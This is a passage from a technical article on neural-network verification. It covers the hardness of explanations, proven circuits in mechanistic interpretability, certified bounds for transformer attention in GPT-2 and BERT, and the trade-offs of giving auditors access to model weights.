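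**Finding a smallest sufficient set** adds a search over sets to a check that is already hard. It requires deciding whether fixing some set of at most k features preserves the decision for all values of the others. When k = 0, this means checking only the empty set. For larger k, there may be many sets to try even with an instant verifier, since 30 features have about 30 million subsets of size ten. Most methods don't look for a smallest set because the deletion algorithm can find a subset-minimal one with only 30 checks.

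**Computing exact Shapley values** can be at least as hard as counting the inputs a network accepts. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, "accept" counts as 1 and "reject" as 0, and absent features take both values equally often. The Shapley values then add up to the output for the explained input minus the average output over all inputs, so we can use them to calculate how many inputs the network accepts. For the three-input network and (1, 1, 0), the values are 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24. They add up to 3/8, so the average output is 1 − 3/8 = 5/8 and the network accepts five of the eight inputs. Counting the accepted inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any.

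Using a single baseline avoids the average, but the problem is still hard. Suppose we add a feature i to any network whose features are 0 or 1, so that the new network accepts exactly when i is 1 and the original network accepts. Suppose also that every feature is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the explained input. Adding i to a coalition then changes the output only if the original network accepts the input with the coalition's features at 1 and the rest at 0. The Shapley value of i is therefore positive exactly when the original network accepts at least one input. An exact method may have to account for every coalition, so VeriSHAP's running time depends on how many it can handle together.

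### Why hard problems can still have practical solutions

These results describe the hardest networks of a given size. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) shows how difficult a small network can be. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it again to its own output doubles the number of linear pieces, so a network with a single input variable and 40 neurons can apply it 20 times and produce more than a million pieces. However, a trained network need not have this structure.

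Grohe shows that deciding whether a network's output is zero everywhere takes only polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. For example, a network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most n + 1 linear pieces to check. This result helps little with images, because the number of pieces can grow roughly as nᵐ for m inputs, and even a small digit image has 784 inputs.

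Verifiers work on larger networks because they don't check every piece. In a small perturbation region, many neurons never switch, and one bound can settle many cases at once. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. In the problems that had counterexamples, a gradient search found one before any splitting began. For the proofs, a satisfiability solver recorded which neuron states imply others. These implications let α,β-CROWN solve more problems in less time on all four benchmarks.

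A user can therefore learn more about a particular network by running a verifier with a time limit than from the verification problem's worst-case complexity. The hardness results still mean that, unless P = NP, no complete verifier will be fast on every network, so the verifier may return "unknown".

### Proofs about the computation inside a network

A proof that a set of features is sufficient doesn't show how the network reaches its decision, because two networks that compute the same function have the same sufficient sets even if their neurons differ. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computation instead. One of its aims is to find circuits, parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when the remaining components are patched, meaning fixed at chosen values.

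In the three-input network, for example, the first neuron could be a circuit for decisions near (1, 1, 0). If each feature moves by at most 0.1 without leaving the cube, the second neuron's output stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Fixing that output at 0.5 therefore changes the score by at most 0.1, while fixing it at 0 changes the score by up to 0.6. Over the whole cube, fixing it at 0.5 can change the score by 1.

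Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove such limits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, give both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs over a region of inputs. In a second type of proof, they fix the circuit's input and let the other components take any values that inputs in the region can produce.

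Their basic algorithm applies the deletion algorithm to components instead of features. They compared a version that tests each removal on sampled inputs with one that requires a proof. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other data sets. The table gives averages over 100 circuits, and "robust" is the share of circuits that stayed within the permitted difference over the whole region.

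| Data | Components, sampling | Robust, sampling | Time, sampling | Components, proof | Robust, proof | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

The proven circuits are robust by construction, so their size is the more informative result. They needed only 0.7 to 3.3 more components on average. But computing them took 10 to 50 minutes on two of the data sets, three minutes on aircraft taxiing and about 16 minutes on traffic signs, all for small vision networks.

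Minimality is also more complicated for circuits, because adding a component can break a circuit, whereas a sufficient set of features stays sufficient when features are added. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a network combines its components with XOR, so two identical components cancel out. One component alone computes the right answer, and adding an identical pair doesn't change it. Removing any one of the three then breaks the circuit, although removing the pair would not. The deletion algorithm can therefore stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. They prove that the algorithm finds a subset-minimal circuit if the circuit must withstand changes to both the input and the patched values, and the regions over which these can vary meet certain conditions.

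*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the discovered circuit stays the same after a limited number of changes to the example data. This makes the discovery more reliable but does not prove that the circuit agrees with the network throughout a region of inputs.

### How far proofs about transformers reach

Current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their attention heads decide how much weight to give each token when processing another. A head computes a score sⱼ for each token and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

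aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ).

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) identifies this step as the reason transformers are harder to verify than feedforward networks. The scores are also hard to bound, because computing them involves multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how verifiers enclose each of these operations between linear functions, as they do for a ReLU.

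Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of the information such bounds can lose. Suppose three attention weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. These ranges alone allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so the first might not be the largest. But the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so when the first is 0.5, the second can be at most 0.3. The first token therefore always gets the most attention. Their method keeps the sum constraint and represents products of input-dependent quantities as polynomials.

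They applied it to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and to BERT-tiny, a small text classifier. Within the region, every number in the embeddings can change by up to ε. The last column gives the share of cases in which sampling and gradient attacks found no change. This share is an approximate upper limit on what any method could certify.

| Network | What must stay the same | ε | Certified | No change found |
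|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | predicted class | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | most-attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small | most-attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | most-attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 small | next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
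| GPT-2 small | next token, whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | – |

Zhang and colleagues believe they are the first to verify the outputs of a model with 124 million parameters. However, they prove only the first-layer attention results fully analytically. For deeper layers and the final output, they estimate the approximation error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and ε found no counterexample, but a larger error between the samples could still invalidate a certificate. The next-token results are therefore not proofs in the sense used for ReLU networks above.

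The regions are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word.

These proofs can still help test claims about a model's components. Researchers had previously found two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify the most-attended token on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other. They describe this difference as invisible when inspecting single inputs. But the heads already differed on the unchanged prompts, where the first showed the expected pattern on all 60 and the second on 36.

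Researchers have fully proven output ranges for much smaller transformers, such as the vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition, which have at most 76,000 parameters and take 3,072 numbers as input. Ladner and colleagues also describe a benchmark of image generators with up to 68 million parameters. The benchmark includes a vision transformer, but its networks have only five inputs, which specify the distance to a vehicle and some random variation.

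A language model's answer usually consists of many tokens, so a proof about the next token covers only the first step. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. Their algorithm uses the model's internal features to search the continuations most likely to be harmful first, which gives useful lower bounds even when harmful answers are very rare. The method works on much more capable models, but its guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, not to a region of inputs.

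### Auditors without the weights

Range analysis requires the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, to compute with the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need this access because it allows stronger attacks, more thorough study of a model's internal workings, and tests that train the model further. The verification competition provided an example of the advantage for attacks. On one benchmark, SobolBox, which uses only queries, missed most of the counterexamples that a gradient search found.

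Developers have reasons to refuse access to the weights, mainly that someone could leak or steal them and that an audit could reveal trade secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists reducing some of the risks of deeper access as an advantage of black-box access. "De facto white-box" access would address the risk of theft, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The auditor must still make sure that the network on those servers is the one the public uses. Comparing the two on the same inputs would expose many substitutions but couldn't rule them all out. Counterexamples are also easier to share than proofs. Anyone who can query the three-input network can confirm that it rejects (0, 0, 0), but without the weights they would have to trust someone else's proof that x1 = 1 guarantees acceptance.
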